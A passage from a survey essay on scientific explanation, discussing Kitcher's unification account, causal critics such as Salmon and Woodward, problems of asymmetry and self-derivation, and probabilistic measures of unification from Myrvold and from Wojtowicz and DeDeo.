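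The same reasoning applies to Salmon's example of John Jones, who takes birth control pills. Facts about male anatomy explain why Jones doesn't become pregnant, and they explain equally well why men who have never taken the pills don't.

Neither verdict depends on a fault inside the bad argument. Kyburg's premises are true and his conclusion follows from them, but his argument fails as an explanation because people who accept the same facts have a better way to organise them. Rejecting it doesn't require advanced chemistry, since people who knew only that table salt dissolves in water would already have a generalisation that covers more than the one about hexed salt.

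Someone could invent the predicate "is either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride", say that all table salt satisfies it, and present the two patterns as one. Kitcher blocks this by requiring that patterns use only projectible predicates, the ones scientists are willing to generalise from observed cases to new ones. His critics have questioned whether this requirement excludes every spurious unification.

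Kitcher also considers a subtler version of Kyburg's example. A magician could hex any sample of salt, so all salt is hexable. The argument "this is hexable salt, and hexable salt dissolves in water, so this dissolves" covers exactly as many cases as the ordinary one, so counting conclusions gives no reason to reject it. Someone could even add "hexable" throughout chemistry without losing anything. Kitcher therefore appeals to a further principle of simplicity, that we should drop clauses a derivation doesn't need. This principle isn't one of his three standards, but it resembles the ban on idle terms that Roche and Sober later used to repair Friedman's definition. He concedes that an argument from hexability is not as bad as Kyburg's original, and that one could reasonably call it untidy instead of non-explanatory.

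### From Newton to pure mathematics

Kitcher says the account applies widely. Newton's successors tried to extend his reasoning by looking for other forces that work like gravity. Early chemists reused a more modest pattern. If a compound contains p atoms of one element, of atomic weight x, for every q atoms of another, of atomic weight y, then the two elements combine in the weight ratio px:qy. Water has two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 for each oxygen atom of weight 16, so the ratio is 2:16, or 1:8. A chemist who believed that water was HO, and gave oxygen a weight of 8, got the same ratio from the same pattern. Chemists later extended the pattern backwards, as geneticists did with theirs, by deriving formulas such as H₂O from rules about how many bonds each element forms, and then deriving those rules from the arrangement of electrons in atoms.

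Darwin's theory was hard to fit into Hempel's scheme because it has no central equations. Kitcher reconstructs it as a family of patterns of argument. One explains why two groups of organisms share a trait: both descend from one ancestral species, almost all members of that species had the trait, and parents passed it on along both lines of descent. We can fill in this pattern with bats, moles and a five-digit forelimb, or with many other groups and traits. Another pattern explains why a trait has become universal in a group: members of an ancestral population differed in some heritable respect, those with one variant left more surviving offspring, no new variant arose, and enough generations passed for the advantage to accumulate.

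Kitcher holds that a gain in unification justifies a change of belief only when there is no strong standing argument against the change. He gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener and his supporters showed that moving continents would unify many facts about rocks, living species and ancient climates. But geologists had a seemingly compelling argument that continents can't move, and nobody had answered it to their satisfaction. Darwin, by contrast, had met Kitcher's condition by answering the main objections to his theory, including the gaps in the fossil record. The condition makes Kitcher's account more plausible, but it also makes unification only one of several guides to what to believe.

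Kitcher's account also applies to mathematics, where there are no causes. Suppose a smooth function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other. It must equal zero somewhere in between, and a drawing makes this obvious, because a pencil can't get from below the axis to above it without crossing. The mathematician Bernard Bolzano accepted that the drawing shows the theorem is true but denied that it shows why. He wanted a proof from the properties of the real numbers, which Karl Weierstrass later completed. Kitcher compares the flaw in the drawing with the irrelevance of the spell. The proof from the real numbers extends to every continuous function, including those too jagged to draw, whereas the argument from smooth curves applies only to the original case. So mathematicians seem to prefer the explanation they can reuse, and the reason can't be that it cites a cause.

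### Causes as a product of explanation

Kitcher holds that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". On this view, we regard one thing as causing another because the arguments that best unify our beliefs derive the second from the first. Most people would say the reverse, that causes exist whether or not anyone looks for them and explanations report them. The flagpole and its shadow are the obvious test of Kitcher's view, since he has to show that the best arguments derive the shadow's length from the flagpole's height without assuming that the height is the cause.

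In Kitcher's account, people can blame a stone for a broken window without first comparing sets of argument patterns, because as children they picked up causal beliefs from their elders, often just by learning to talk. He suggests those beliefs go back to earlier generations' attempts to organise what they knew, and that science has continued the same work more carefully.

If Kitcher is right, he has an answer to a problem that goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we see one event follow another but never see one cause the other. Salmon, who held that explanations cite causes, accepted that he had to explain how we know about them, and appealed to controlled experiments. Kitcher examines one of Salmon's cases, in which two billiard balls roll across a transparent table, lit from above, and collide. Their shadows on the floor also meet and change direction. We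 believe that one ball deflected the other, but we don't believe this of the shadows. Salmon's test is to shine a light from below, so that one shadow vanishes while the balls still collide. The remaining shadow still changes direction, so the vanished one wasn't responsible.

But someone might run a different experiment, in which the balls never meet. Their shadows then don't meet or change direction either, and this seems to support the claim that shadows deflect each other. Salmon's experiment is clearly the right one, but we can know that only if we already know a good deal about what causes what. Controlled experiments can add to our causal knowledge but can't be its original source. Kitcher can explain the difference between balls and shadows without presupposing any such knowledge. We can derive the path of a shadow from the path of the object that casts it and the way light travels,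 even if the shadow meets no others. A pattern that appealed to collisions between shadows would cover far fewer cases.

The thesis would also help identify which mechanisms are fundamental. For example, neon doesn't react with other elements because its outer shell of electrons is full. In any one encounter between neon and another substance, the full shell is only one detail of a long causal history, and studying that encounter more closely wouldn't pick it out as the explanation. Kitcher argues that it stands out because a general theory of bonding, which covers every element, uses the filling of shells to derive which compounds can form.

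The main objection to Kitcher, as the philosopher David Lewis put it, is that the world might not be unified. Many events may have unrelated causes, and someone determined to unify them could still derive them from a few principles that have nothing to do with those causes. If causes exist independently of our theories, the best-unified arguments could therefore give the wrong causes.

Kitcher denies that causes are independent in this way. He defines a correct explanation as an argument that would belong to the explanatory store in the limit, if scientists kept revising their beliefs and language by rational principles, including the search for unification. For him, a cause that never appeared in that final store is a contradiction in terms. The world could still turn out to be messy, in which case the final store would need many patterns.

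This makes causes knowable, but it has a consequence that many philosophers won't accept. An asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs long before anyone had beliefs to organise, and it is odd to think that whether it caused their extinction depends on what scientists would conclude if they continued their inquiry forever. Kitcher accepts this consequence because he thinks the alternative leaves causal knowledge unexplained. He also admits that a full defence would have to trace our picture of causes step by step from some primitive beginning to the present, and that he can't provide one.

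## The causal objection: direction, spurious unity and explanations that unify nothing

Most of Kitcher's critics hold that to explain an event is to say what caused it. Salmon and James Woodward developed the best-known versions of this view.

In the 1980s Salmon held that an explanation traces the causal processes that led to an event and the points where those processes met. His test for a causal process was whether it can carry a mark. If someone chalks a rolling billiard ball, the chalk is still on it a metre further along. If someone holds red glass against a wall while a spotlight sweeps across it, the spot turns red at the glass and white again just past it. So the ball's earlier motion helps explain its later motion, but the spot's earlier position doesn't explain its later one.

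Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), asks what would change under an intervention, meaning a change to one factor that could affect the outcome only through that factor. *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry* (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord 2018) uses a version of his definition of an actual cause. The value X had is an actual cause of the value Y had if, along some route from X to Y, an intervention on X would change Y while the direct causes of Y off that route keep their actual values.

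This test handles the flagpole case. With the sun at 30 degrees, adding a metre to a ten-metre pole lengthens the shadow from 17.3 metres to about 19. But if someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end, the pole is still ten metres tall. The same test handles other counterexamples to Hempel's account. Removing the spell doesn't stop the salt from dissolving, John Jones doesn't become pregnant if he stops taking the pills, and pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm. We can also apply the test to one explanation at a time, without comparing whole sets of arguments.

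Causal theorists can also account for the appeal of unity. A few kinds of cause operate in many places, so people who trace the causes of the tides and of the planets' orbits find gravity both times, and their explanations look alike. On this view, unity is often a by-product of explaining well, and it is a mistake to treat it as what makes the explanations work.

### The flagpole's origin

Kitcher reached the same verdict on the flagpole using a pattern he called origin and development, which derives an object's size from the conditions in which it formed and the changes it has undergone since. For a flagpole, these might be the length the factory cut it to and any later damage. The same pattern covers people, mountains and particles.

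Deriving the pole's height from its shadow then fails in the same way as the argument from the spell. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows adds no conclusions to those of the origin pattern. It also can't replace the origin pattern, because transparent objects, light sources and objects in the dark cast no shadows.

Kitcher anticipates a critic who replies that a tower in the dark would cast a shadow of a definite length if someone lit it, and that we could derive the tower's height from that disposition. But a derivation for a pane of glass would need a different disposition, to cast a shadow when someone coats it with something opaque, and a derivation for a lamp would need another. The critic must therefore use many patterns, or a single pattern with a predicate that joins all the dispositions with "or". Kitcher rejects that predicate as unprojectible, as he does the artificial predicate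 that lumps hexed salt with unhexed.

This gives the right answer about the flagpole, but for reasons that seem irrelevant. Mulnix imagines a world where every object casts a shadow. The shadow pattern would then cover as much as its rival, but shadows still wouldn't seem to explain heights. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, finds a similar problem in the actual world. If nobody knows how an old tower was built but someone has measured its shadow, we can derive its height from the shadow pattern but not from the origin pattern. Kitcher could insist that we compare the patterns as if we had complete information, but he wanted to avoid such idealisations.

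Gijsbers also questions the appeal to dispositions. Saying that a tower would cast a shadow if someone lit it is already close to making a causal claim. If scientists' accepted beliefs include many such statements, Kitcher starts with causal beliefs and can't claim to have produced them by organising the other beliefs.

### Laws that work in both directions

Barnes (1992) presented a harder case in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* and concluded that Kitcher's theory has a "fatal deficiency". Barnes imagined a closed system of particles that obey Newton's laws. If we know the complete state of the system at one time, we can use the laws to derive its state at any later time. But we can also use them to derive its state at any earlier time, and that derivation seems to unify just as well.

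Khalifa and colleagues give an example with billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, which is at rest and has the same mass, and the collision loses no kinetic energy. The square of A's speed before the collision must then equal the sum of the squares of the two balls' speeds afterwards. If A arrives at 1 metre per second and leaves at 0.6, B must leave at 0.8, because 1 = 0.36 + 0.64. This derivation seems to explain B's speed. The same equation also lets us derive A's initial speed from the two later speeds, but nobody thinks A arrived at 1 metre per second because of how B moved afterwards.

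Kitcher's reply about the flagpole doesn't help here, because there is no equivalent of an object without a shadow. Gijsbers generalises the point with a pattern he calls "end and regression", which derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes that led to it. This pattern can't derive final states, but the origin pattern can't derive initial ones, so if information is complete and the laws are time-symmetric, neither pattern covers more than the other.

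Mulnix defends Kitcher with two arguments from the philosopher Todd Jones. The first concerns cases where the only precise derivation runs backwards, from effect to cause, as when someone infers from a footprint that a person walked on the beach. Jones says that we can still derive part of the conclusion forwards, using general patterns about where people live and why they go for walks. Such derivations contain placeholders ("some person", "some motive"), which investigators can use to decide what to look for next. Since they reuse patterns that we need anyway, Jones counts them as more unifying than a precise derivation from the footprint. But this stretches Kitcher's rules, because his measure counts conclusions, and deriving a vaguer conclusion leaves the precise one underived.

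Jones also argues that patterns belong to families. The forward use of Newton's laws resembles the origin pattern and many others that start from earlier conditions, and this resemblance adds to its unifying power. Someone might answer that the backward use belongs to an equally large family. Jones replies that backward derivations can't tell us about the present or future, and often fail even for the past, because rising entropy wipes out traces. A cup of lukewarm water might once have been hot water with ice in it, or it might have been lukewarm all along. We can derive the final temperature from either beginning, but we can't tell from that temperature which beginning actually occurred.

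This is a good reply for most sciences, which describe things on a scale where traces of the past disappear. It doesn't apply to Barnes's system, because he assumes that we know every particle's position and velocity. Under Newton's laws, a description of every molecule in the lukewarm water would still determine whether there had been ice in it. Mulnix concludes that Jones has rescued Kitcher, but Jones's reply works only when our information is coarse.

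Roger Sansom and Jannai Shields reject some existing defences of Kitcher and develop others. They argue that his critics are wrong to treat the direction of explanation as knowable a priori, and that unificationism is sensitive to the right empirical facts. On their view, its dependence on entropy, or on which objects cast shadows, looks less like a defect. Their view also raises a fair question about Barnes's example. A film of a universe containing only a few particles bouncing off each other would look equally lawful in either direction, and our confidence that the universe's earlier states explain its later ones might come from habits we learned in a very different world. But billiard balls are part of our world, and here we do judge that A's motion explains B's.

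Khalifa and colleagues share Kitcher's view that explanations are inferences. They hold that a genuine explanation must remain a good inference when we suppose that the premises of its rivals are false. This test easily gives the right answer for the tower. Suppose that the architect had designed a building of a different height. The inference from the actual shadow to the actual height then fails, so the shadow doesn't explain the height. The test gives no clear result for the billiard balls. Suppose that a third ball had set A moving, and that it had arrived at a different speed. It could still have sent A off at 1 metre per second by hitting it at another angle, so the backward inference survives. If we rule out all such alternatives, the correct explanation fails the test too. Khalifa and colleagues get the right answer only by using Woodward's definition of a cause to decide what to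 hold fixed. They maintain that the inference is still what explains, but they needed causal facts to choose the right one.

Gerhard Schurz, another unificationist, draws a similar conclusion about single events. If, under a deterministic law, A happens exactly when B does, then anything correlated with A is equally correlated with B, so unity gives no reason to prefer explaining A by B over explaining B by A. He thinks we need causal theories to explain events, but that we accept those theories because they unify.

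### Facts that explain themselves

Unificationists also have to exclude sets of arguments that score well on unification but explain nothing. The simplest such set uses only the pattern "α, therefore α", where any accepted statement can replace α. With this single pattern we can derive everything we believe. Kitcher's first answer is that the pattern isn't stringent, because it places no restriction on what replaces α.

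But we can make self-derivation stringent. Suppose we take the last sentence of Kitcher's Mendelian pattern, which states the expected distribution of traits among the offspring of a cross, and use it as both premise and conclusion. We then allow the blanks to be filled only in ways that produce sentences geneticists can already derive from the original pattern. The new pattern keeps every conclusion of the original, and its conditions are at least as strict, but now the three-to-one ratio of red to white pea plants explains itself. If we treat every other pattern in science the same way, the resulting set ranks at least as high as the real one, and every fact explains itself.

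Kitcher noticed this problem in 1981 and proposed a further requirement. If we could relax a pattern's filling instructions and then derive any sentence at all, the unification is spurious. He reasoned that the specific vocabulary in such a pattern contributes nothing to the derivations.

Gijsbers argues that the requirement excludes too much and too little. It rules out every pattern whose conclusion is just a dummy letter, including ordinary logical steps. For example, a rose may be red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. This may be a good explanation, but its form is "α; if α then β; so β", and with the restrictions removed β could be any sentence. The requirement also fails to exclude self-derivations whose conclusion contains some fixed words, such as "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon". We can never derive a sentence about the boiling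 point of water from this pattern, however far we relax the instructions. The genetic example meets the requirement for the same reason.

This is a serious defect in Kitcher's definition, but it has a natural repair. Self-derivation seems to unify only because Kitcher counts patterns and conclusions but doesn't directly count premises. Schurz and Karel Lambert do count them, dividing what we believe into basic statements and those we can derive from the basic ones. Deriving an observation from something else increases unification. Adding a new hypothesis to the basic statements reduces it by more than deriving one observation increases it, so a hypothesis has to account for several observations to produce a net gain. Deriving a statement from itself leaves the basic statements unchanged and adds no unification. Gijsbers accepts that this solves the problem. But the repair returns to something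 like Friedman's count of brute facts, and Schurz and Lambert don't specify the exact sizes of the gains and losses.

The repair also doesn't rule out accidental generalisations. Gijsbers imagines that a tornado has destroyed a town, and that all we know about its people comes from a list of their names, their clubs and whether they were bald. The list shows that every member of the Rotary Club was bald. If the club was large enough, this generalisation lets us derive many entries in the list from few premises, so it improves the score on both Kitcher's measure and Schurz and Lambert's. But a man's membership doesn't explain his baldness. Kitcher might object that "member of the Rotary Club" isn't a projectible predicate, since nobody would expect the next recruit to be bald. This is probably right, but the reason seems to be that joining a club doesn't cause baldness.

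In another case, from *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, Roland (2008) puts "God willed that" in front of every premise in every scientific argument and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. All the old conclusions still follow from the same number of patterns, and each new pattern is exactly as hard to fill in as the one it replaces. The new patterns arguably unify better, because they all share a common form. Roland argues that Kitcher can't dismiss God's will as idle, because for Kitcher we judge what is idle by the patterns we have already accepted. He recommends accepting that the world has a causal order independent of our theories.

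Kitcher has a better answer than Roland allows. He can apply the principle he used for "hexable" salt, which is to drop any clause a derivation doesn't need. If we delete every mention of God from the new arguments, their conclusions still follow, and we can check this without first deciding which set of patterns is correct. The principle doesn't help with "α, therefore α", which contains nothing to delete. So Roland's example shows only that Kitcher needs this principle, while Gijsbers's shows that Kitcher's three standards measure the wrong thing.

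### Explaining without unifying

All these objections concern arguments that unify without explaining. Gijsbers also claims that some explanations explain without unifying. In an example he takes from Schurz, you are in your third-floor office when your colleague Peter falls past the window. Someone tells you that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet. Schurz thinks this explains the fall because a fire brigade's test needs less explanation than a falling colleague, and so it leaves our beliefs better connected overall.

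Gijsbers replies that the test can't be less surprising than the fall. If such a test has a one in ten thousand chance of happening on a given day, and it guarantees that Peter falls past the window, then his fall that day is at least as likely. Schurz says that a fact stops needing explanation once we can see how it might have come about, which he distinguishes from its being probable. But if we can see how the test might have come about, we can see the same about the fall, and anyone could think of other ways for Peter to fall out of a building. We wanted to know which of them had happened. According to Gijsbers, we stop asking questions after hearing about the fire brigade because we aren't curious about its schedule.

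This is a good argument against Schurz but a weaker one against Kitcher, who counts types of argument. The fire brigade story needs a new premise but no new type of argument, because we constantly explain what people do by their jobs and plans.

Gijsbers's historical example is Max Planck's work on black-body radiation, the light that a perfectly absorbing body gives off when hot. Planck accounted for its spectrum by supposing that energy comes in discrete amounts, or quanta. Gijsbers says this supposition explained the spectrum even though it broke many of the connections that physicists had drawn from the wave theory of light. Planck was unwilling to believe in particles of light, but Gijsbers holds that if he had believed in them, he would have been right to regard his theory as a good explanation. Gijsbers concludes that unity matters only as a reason to believe an explanation's premises,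 which are more credible when they fit what we already accept.

A unificationist can point out that the quantum hypothesis later unified many phenomena, including the photoelectric effect and atomic spectra. Kitcher defines correct explanation by what scientists would accept in the long run, so a temporary loss of unity doesn't refute him. To refute him, we would need an explanation that never fitted into any wider pattern. Planck's did eventually fit into one, though there may be others that never do.

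Superseded theories are a bigger problem. Since Kitcher admits only the best-unifying arguments to the explanatory store, a theory that unifies slightly less well than its successor seems to explain nothing once we have the successor. Newton's account of the tides would have lost its explanatory power when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. Kitcher can say that Newton's derivations were acceptable explanations for people who held eighteenth-century beliefs. But physicists who know general relativity still say that the moon's pull explains the tides, and they don't mean only that people once had reason to think so.

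Woodward has argued that the obvious remedy, letting explanation come in degrees so that Newton's theory explains a good deal and Einstein's more, would undo Kitcher's solution to the older problems. Kitcher excluded the arguments from the shadow and the spell because other arguments unify better. If an argument that unifies less well can still explain something to some degree, then the spell partly explains why the salt dissolves, when in fact it doesn't explain it at all. A causal theorist avoids this difficulty, because Newton's theory describes roughly how the tides would change if the moon were closer or heavier, while the spell makes no difference to the salt.

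Margaret Morrison, in *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), argues from the history of science that a theory can unify phenomena without explaining them. In the early 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell modelled electricity and magnetism with an ether of spinning vortices, separated by small particles that acted as idle wheels. He soon stopped relying on the details of this model and derived his equations with general methods from mechanics, which physicists can apply to a system without knowing what its hidden parts are like. The resulting theory unified electricity, magnetism and light, but it didn't describe the mechanism that produced the effects. Maxwell could unify so much partly because his mathematics let him leave that mechanism out.

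Morrison's history is good evidence that scientists can unify phenomena and still lack an explanation they want. It is less clear whether Maxwell's theory was unexplanatory. Physicists later gave up the ether, so there was no machinery of the kind Maxwell had looked for, but his equations still explain why light bends when it enters glass. Anyone who says the theory explained nothing because it lacked a mechanism already assumes that explanations need mechanisms.

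### Explanations without causes

Causal theories have a gap too. Khalifa and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. At every moment, some pair of exactly opposite points on the equator has the same temperature. The reason lies in the difference we get when we subtract the temperature at the opposite point from the temperature where we are. If it is 30 degrees here and 20 degrees on the other side, the difference is +10. Measured from the other side, it is −10. As we travel halfway round the equator, the difference must therefore go from +10 to −10. Temperature varies continuously, so the difference must be zero somewhere on the way, and there the two opposite points have the same temperature.

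The argument uses the intermediate value theorem, which Bolzano wanted to prove without a drawing, and no facts about winds, oceans or sunlight. A meteorologist could trace the causes of the temperature at two matching points, but this would only explain why those two points match. If the weather had been different, another pair would have matched, and the mathematical argument explains why there had to be one.

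This explanation also has a direction. The matching points don't explain why temperature is continuous, or why the theorem is true. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that causation can't be the source of every explanatory asymmetry. Here logic is enough to account for the asymmetry, because the matching points follow from continuity and the theorem, but continuity doesn't follow from the matching points. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, accept that if there are non-causal explanations, a better theory of causation will give us only part of a theory of explanation.

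The example counts against Salmon's view that all explanations of why something happens are causal. It gives less support to unificationism. A unificationist can say that the theorem explains because mathematicians use it repeatedly, but someone who follows the argument about temperatures seems to understand the result without knowing any other use of the theorem. Unificationism still applies to such cases, whereas a theory that defines explanation by causes excludes them.

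Baron and Norton (2021), in *Metaphysical Explanation*, extend Kitcher's account further, to metaphysical claims such as "a set exists because its members do". They argue that the extended account gives these explanations the right direction and prevents any fact from explaining itself. They say the ban on self-explanation comes directly from Kitcher's theory, but Gijsbers's examples suggest that the theory contains no such ban.

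### Two settlements

Salmon came to think that the causal and unification accounts were compatible, with causal explanation applying mainly to events and unification mainly to laws. Other philosophers have tried to join the two accounts more closely.

Strevens derives unity from causes. He starts with a detailed, true description of the causal process that led to an event, from which we can deduce that the event occurred. He then removes every detail the deduction doesn't need and makes the rest as general as possible. Suppose that a red brick weighing 2.1 kilograms hits a window at nine metres per second, and the window breaks. We can drop the colour and the exact weight and speed, which leaves roughly the claim that something hard hit the glass with enough momentum. These are the factors that made a difference. The same abstract description fits many other broken windows, so the explanation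 unifies them as a by-product of removing irrelevant detail.

One can always make a description more general by adding an unrelated alternative with "or", so Strevens restricts this procedure by requiring that the processes an abstract description covers be causally alike. This requirement serves the same purpose as Kitcher's ban on unprojectible predicates, but its standard is causal similarity. Strevens's account correctly excludes spells from the explanation, since the salt dissolves without them, and it takes the direction of explanation from the direction of causation. However, it assumes that we can already tell what causes what, which was the problem Kitcher hoped to solve.

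Sorin Bangu makes unification the wider framework and adds causes to it. He contrasts Friedman's global understanding with local understanding, which concerns a single phenomenon and is all we can get from tracing a cause. Bangu thinks a good unifying theory provides both, because it improves our description of the phenomena it covers. For example, Kepler found that the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and orbits it in 11.86 years, and both 5.2³ and 11.86² are about 141. We can derive Kepler's constant from Newton's theory as 4π²/GM, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. This explains why the constant is the same for every planet and shows that it would be different around a heavier star.

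On Bangu's account, a genuine unifying theory must also involve fewer kinds of things than the phenomena it explains. Newton's theory has only masses and forces, where the older laws had planets, falling bodies and gases. This requirement excludes the conjunction of Kepler's laws with Boyle's, which contains everything the separate laws contain and lets us recover them only in their original form. If there were a satisfactory theory of causation, Bangu would also require the explanans to cause the explanandum, which would settle the flagpole case. Without such a theory, he thinks the flagpole problem disappears, because "the pole causes the shadow" has no clear meaning.

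That last step needs more support. People judged that the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height long before they had any theory of causation, and they still would if every such theory failed. Bangu's standard is also very demanding. He grants that genuine explanations are rare, and even Maxwell's theory falls short on his view, because electric and magnetic fields remain different kinds of thing in it. It is more plausible that theories that meet his standard are an especially valuable kind of explanation than that a burst tyre doesn't explain why a car overturned.

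Strevens and Bangu both rely on causes to give explanations of events their direction, so neither of their solutions saves Kitcher's thesis that causation derives from explanation. Barnes's example still counts against that thesis when our information is complete, and a unificationist who accepts only the best-unifying arguments still has no good account of how a superseded theory explains. The problem of self-derivation looks more tractable. Counting premises excludes self-derivations, but only if someone can say how much to penalize an extra premise and how much to credit a derived fact, which Schurz and Lambert left open.

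## Measuring unification with probability and with description length

Schurz and Lambert needed a common unit for the drawback of adding a premise and the value of deriving a fact. Information theory offers the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Philosophers and scientists have used bits to measure how closely a hypothesis ties separate pieces of evidence together and how much it shortens a description of the facts.

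### What one fact tells us about another

Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem, so that evidence supports a hypothesis when the evidence is likelier if the hypothesis is true. On his account, a theory unifies two phenomena when it makes them informative about each other, although they would otherwise seem unrelated. Given background knowledge b, the information that p₁ provides about p₂ is

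I(p₁, p₂ | b) = log₂ [ P(p₁ & p₂ | b) / (P(p₁ | b) × P(p₂ | b)) ].

If the two are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies them is the amount by which assuming h increases this quantity:

U = I(p₁, p₂ | h & b) − I(p₁, p₂ | b).

*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) gives an example with two lists, each of which reports ten tosses of a fair coin. Both lists read HHHTTHTHHT. Any particular list has a probability of 1/1,024. If the lists come from two different coins, the probability of getting both is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, so I is 0. If someone tossed one coin and reported the results twice, the probability of getting both is 1/1,024, so I is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

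Myrvold proves that the support h gets from two pieces of evidence together is the sum of the support it gets from each alone, plus U. Neither list alone favours the one-coin hypothesis over the two-coin hypothesis, but together they favour it by a factor of 1,024. We can therefore prefer the unifying hypothesis without first assuming that nature is simple.

This matters for the dispute over Copernicus. Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus and Ptolemy each needed more than thirty circles to describe the planets, and concluded that the initial choice between them was a matter of taste. Myrvold thinks the evidence favoured Copernicus. Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In Copernicus's system, this happens when the earth overtakes Mars. In one year the earth completes one orbit and Mars completes 1/1.88 = 0.532 of an orbit, so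 the earth gains 0.468 of an orbit a year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 = 2.14 years. Either number can therefore be calculated from the other. In the basic version of Ptolemy's system, Mars moves backwards because it travels on a small extra circle, whose speed can be set independently of the 1.88 years.

Ptolemy knew about the connection and built it into his full system as an extra condition. The full system then gets as much support from the match as Copernicus's does. But nothing in the basic system gives reason to expect the extra condition, so the full system was much less probable than the basic one to begin with.

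The measure also deals with the conjunction problem that Hempel and Oppenheim left open. If our hypothesis is "the Boyle–Charles law and Graham's law", both laws are certain once we assume it, so I = log₂ [1 / (1 × 1)] = 0. If the laws were independent beforehand, the conjunction doesn't unify them. The same calculation gives zero when the conjunction of any set of independent facts is used to "explain" those facts. The one exception, which Myrvold mentions in a note, is a pair of facts that made each other less probable beforehand. Their conjunction gets a positive score, though not for any interesting reason.

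### Two readings of eight values

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, reach nearly the same measure from psychology. They want to show that the features people value in explanations are terms in a Bayesian calculation. Let E be an explanation and x₁, …, xₙ the data. By Bayes' theorem, log P(E | x) equals log P(x | E) plus the log of E's prior probability, minus a constant that is the same for every explanation. If we multiply and divide P(x | E) by the product of the separate probabilities P(xᵢ | E), its logarithm splits in two:

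log P(x | E) = Σ log P(xᵢ | E) + log [ P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E) ].

They call the first term descriptiveness. It measures how well E predicts each piece of data in isolation. The second term, co-explanation, measures how much better E predicts the data together than it would if the data were unconnected. Co-explanation is Myrvold's I with E assumed, before he subtracts the background.

Suppose that two instruments each show a whole number from 1 to 8, and both read 5. One hypothesis is that both instruments report a single quantity, which is equally likely to have any of the eight values. Another is that they report two independent quantities, each equally likely to have any value. A third is that both report a quantity whose value is exactly 5. In bits, the scores are:

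| Hypothesis | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | log₂ P(both readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown value | −6 | 3 | −3 |
| Two independent values | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| One value, exactly 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both readings share one unknown value, each has a probability of 1/8. The pair also has a probability of 1/8, because the second reading must match the first. Co-explanation is therefore log₂ [(1/8) / (1/64)] = 3. If the values are independent, the pair has a probability of 1/64, so the ratio is 1 and co-explanation is log₂ 1 = 0. Co-explanation is also 0 if the value is fixed at 5, because every probability is then 1.

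So the hypothesis that predicts the readings perfectly gets the same co-explanation score as the hypothesis that they are unrelated. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept this, because if the data couldn't have varied, knowing one reading adds no information about the other. Co-explanation measures how far a prediction depends on a connection between the data, so a hypothesis with a high score isn't necessarily the best explanation, and one that scores zero can still be good.

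Myrvold faces the same result with the published systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus, which specified every number and entailed the observations. He therefore applies his measure to each theory with those numbers left blank. This resembles Kitcher's claim that a pattern of argument without blanks unifies nothing.

Newton's argument for the inverse-square law shows how a theory with an unknown parameter can unify. In this theory, a single force directed at the sun acts on every planet and varies as some unknown power λ of distance. Newton showed that if a nearly circular orbit turns by p degrees in each revolution, then λ = 1/(p/360 + 1)² − 3. The planets' orbits hardly turn at all, so p is about 0 and λ is about −2. This value entails Kepler's law relating the planets' periods to their distances. Two facts that seemed unrelated, the near-absence of turning and Kepler's law, therefore determine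 the same number. Similarly, the physicist Jean Perrin argued for atoms from 13 phenomena that, if atoms exist, can all be used to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance.

Co-explanation, the share of the total that we attribute to unification, also depends on which variables we record. Suppose we record the first reading and the difference between the two, 5 and 0. If there is one unknown value, the first reading still has a probability of 1/8, but the difference is certain to be 0. The pair has a probability of 1/8, so co-explanation is log₂ [(1/8) / (1/8 × 1)] = 0. It has fallen by three bits, while descriptiveness has risen by three, from −6 to −3, so the total is unchanged. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point about doctors who might record "temperature minus oxygenation" instead of the two separately.

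Their evidence about whether people value unification is mixed. In one experiment, participants learned about a fictitious disease from sample cases, then judged which of two new patients was likelier to have it. They took account of whether the patients' symptoms fit the correlations in the sample. In another, participants had to explain why Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug to the explanation that she had obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though the disorder would connect this behaviour with many others. The results are compatible, since nobody had observed those other behaviours. People seem to value connections between facts they have more than connections to facts they would have to imagine.

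### A common cause that scores nothing

Lange's objection to Myrvold is that a hypothesis can trace several facts to a single source without making them informative about each other. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, works through a version of Lange's medical example. Jones has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across his cheeks. Lupus could have caused both. Or flu could have caused the pleuritis while an unrelated disease, Bloom's syndrome, caused the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation. But if we assume either hypothesis, the rash gives no further information about his lungs, so I is 0 for both. If the two symptoms tend to occur together in the population, then U is negative for lupus.

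The reason is the same as for the instruments. A diagnosis of lupus fixes the common cause, just as "exactly 5" fixes the value.

Lange's other case is Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in packets. A rival hypothesis is that light doesn't come in packets but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. The two hypotheses connect the phenomena equally well, but only Einstein's explains them. Lange holds that the phenomena also support Einstein's hypothesis more than the rival.

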